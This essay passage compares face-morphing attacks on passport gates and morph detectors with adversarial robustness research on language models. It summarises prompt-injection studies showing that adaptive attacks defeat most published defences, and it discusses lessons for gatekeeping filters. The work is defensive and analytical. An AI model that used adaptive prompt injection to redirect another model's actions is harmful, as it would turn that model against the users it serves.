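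Attackers and defenders have come closest to responding to each other over documents and rules. Organised morphing fraud fits Frontex's 2011 prediction that better chips would shift fraud to the issuing process. Germany responded with new photo rules, which took effect almost seven years after *Der Spiegel* reported on the Peng! passport.

### Three findings from research on adversarial robustness

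Adversarial robustness research examines how well AI systems handle inputs chosen to make them fail. Much of the early work was on image recognition, and much of the recent work is on language models. The results are useful for judging morph detectors because they include more than a decade of failed defences.

Tests on known attacks overstate security. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured this effect for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads while working for somebody else. On average, the most successful known attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, while attacks that adapt to the defence succeeded 41.8% of the time. On a second language model, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that looked strongest against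 known attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

In NIST's tests of single-image detection, the share of morphs caught also fell, from as much as 100% to well below 40%, when the morphing software was unfamiliar. This drop is larger than the one in the language-model study, even though the unfamiliar morphs were only different from the training examples and had not been designed to get past a particular detector.

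Attackers who adapt defeat most defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reported that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences against altered images to be incorrect. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They attacked 12 recent defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers for most of them had reported success rates near zero. Human attackers in an online competition with more than 500 participants succeeded in every scenario.

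There is much less evidence on this point for morphs. Studies such as *Accurate and Robust Neural Networks for Security Related Applications* (2018) have examined how well neural morph detectors withstand small, deliberate changes to an image. But the main evaluations use fixed collections of morphs. A detector that misses 28% of the morphs in such a collection was tested only on images whose makers were not trying to defeat it. Experience with language models suggests that it would miss more if they were, but not how many more.

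Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues compared 16 language models that accept images and 30 general-purpose image networks, with and without further training. Their retrained models had the best results so far on photo collections not used in training. This is progress on unfamiliar morphs, where earlier detectors were weakest, but the test collections were again fixed, so the newest detectors don't settle the question.

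The third finding is that an altered image can mislead a network that classifies ordinary images almost perfectly. Face matchers have the same weakness. In NIST's comparison, their error rates on ordinary photos fell over seven years, but their resistance to morphs improved little or not at all.

Ibsen and colleagues describe a "morphing attack paradox", in which more accurate matchers are more vulnerable to morphs. In *Are GAN-based Morphs Threatening Face Recognition?*, Sarkar, Korshunov and colleagues (2022) found that FaceNet, which was 99.6% accurate on a standard benchmark, accepted 83% of one set of landmark morphs, while VGG-Face, which was 99.0% accurate, accepted only 40%. The pattern is not consistent across their data, because an older matcher that uses no neural network accepted 60% of the same morphs, as many as ArcFace.

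Damer and colleagues also state that their two large matchers were more vulnerable to every kind of morph than two compact, slightly less accurate ones, but their figures don't support this. At an FMR of 0.1%, the large matchers on average accepted more morphs than the compact ones in three of the six sets and fewer in the other three. All four matchers were between 99.58% and 99.80% accurate on the benchmark, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal an effect of accuracy. There is good evidence that higher accuracy gives little protection against morphs, but weaker evidence that it increases vulnerability.

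### Is a morph an adversarial example?

Nasr and colleagues define adversarial examples as inputs modified at test time to cause a misclassification. In the textbook case, an attacker changes a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network mislabels it.

A morph fits this definition poorly. At a gate, the live picture is genuine, and the altered image went into the passport months or years earlier. It is also debatable whether the matcher misclassifies anything, since it scores how alike two faces are and a morph does look like both contributors. Sarkar and colleagues think landmark morphs work so well because the blend keeps pixels from both original photos, which the matcher can use. Their simplest GAN morphs kept no such pixels, and the matchers mostly treated them as a new person, accepting fewer than 10%.

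Morphs fool people much as they fool matchers. In the 2017 experiment, unwarned viewers accepted 68% of equal blends. A textbook adversarial example, by contrast, deceives only the machine. On this view, the matcher is working correctly, but the operator is using it to answer the wrong question.

A gate's purpose is to link one document to one person, not to measure resemblance, and Venkatesh and colleagues write that a morph breaks the "rule of single ownership" behind identity documents. NIST judges matchers by that purpose. In their 2020 report, Ngan and colleagues say that a matcher should reject a morph when comparing it with any of its contributors, including the accomplice whose name is on the passport. By this standard, every acceptance of a morph is an error, however strong the resemblance. *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* also treats a morph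 that passes as a failure of recognition.

Both sides accept that matchers let morphs through, but they disagree about what has failed and how to fix it. If the matchers are at fault, developers should train better ones. If the problem is that matching a traveller to a passport photo isn't enough to verify identity, the gate also needs to check whether the photo contains anyone else's face, or the state needs to control who takes the photo.

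The evidence so far favours checking photos for signs of a second person over relying on face matchers to reject morphs. General improvement in matchers has barely helped, and training them on morphs has left a substantial share of attacks successful or led them to turn away more honest travellers. Differential detectors, which look for a second person, have improved far more in NIST's tests since 2019.

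The dispute doesn't extend to morph detectors, because whether a photo is a blend of two faces has a definite answer. A morph that somebody has altered to pass as bona fide is therefore an adversarial example in the ordinary sense. *ReGenMorph* makes this connection and notes that detectors may rely on statistical patterns that don't correspond to anything visible, as studies of adversarial attacks have shown. An agency that adds a detector to its gates therefore addresses their weakness to morphs but also exposes them to adversarial attacks on the detector.

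### What carries over to other gatekeepers

The 2020 *Robustness* paper lists three broad responses to morphing: trusted capture, morph detection and more robust recognition. Only trusted capture works regardless of the kind of morph. The lesson for other automated systems that decide what to let through, such as remote identity checks and the filters that protect language models, is to control where an input comes from, if possible, before trying to build a classifier that can judge any input.

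Agencies often can't control how a photo is captured, because in a remote identity check the applicant owns the camera. The US Department of Homeland Security is extending its tests of such checks to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents, as Kimery (2026) reports in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*. Broader tests will help buyers, but they will still measure performance only against attacks the testers thought of. If the check flags an applicant, the agency can ask them to come to an office and have their photo taken there.

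A language model that reads emails or web pages has no such option, because reading other people's text is its job. The distinction between single-image and differential detection may still be useful for language models. The 2026 prompt-injection study attributes the failure of existing defences partly to examining each text in isolation, without checking whether the model's actions still serve the user's task. A single-image detector has a similar limitation. For a language model, the user's original request could serve as the reference, as the trusted photo does in differential detection. The study also cites training examples that cover too few attack strategies, and morph detectors are similarly affected by the collections they are trained on.

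When an automated check is inconclusive, a person usually makes the decision. But an officer who compares a morphed passport photo with the traveller is relying on the same resemblance that led the matcher to accept it. A reviewer of remote applications has a similar problem if they see only the deepfake video that the software accepted, although people and software may detect different flaws. A fallback is most useful when it draws on different evidence, such as fingerprints, earlier photos or the additional records that Slovenia checked.

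Attacks on passport checks differ from attacks on language models in several ways, including how many times an attacker can try. An attack on a chatbot that works once in a hundred tries has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 500 tries. Nobody can submit 500 passport applications, and each one that an office catches identifies the accomplice. A detector too weak to be much use as a chatbot filter could therefore still deter passport fraud.

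The rules for passport photos are also clearer than those for language models. *Position* (2025) argues that security problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the early problems in adversarial machine learning, partly because a general-purpose model has no single task to secure. A passport photo should show one person, so testers can count errors exactly. Morph detection is still unsolved, which is discouraging for gatekeepers with vaguer rules.

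Timing also favours the passport authorities. As the title *The Attacker Moves Second* implies, someone attacking a language model can study the latest defence before acting. A fraudster can do the same when applying for a passport, but cannot adapt the morph to later detectors because the photo in the chip is fixed. A morph that passes in 2026 may meet a much better detector at the border in 2034. A state that keeps its application photos could also run each new detector over the whole archive.
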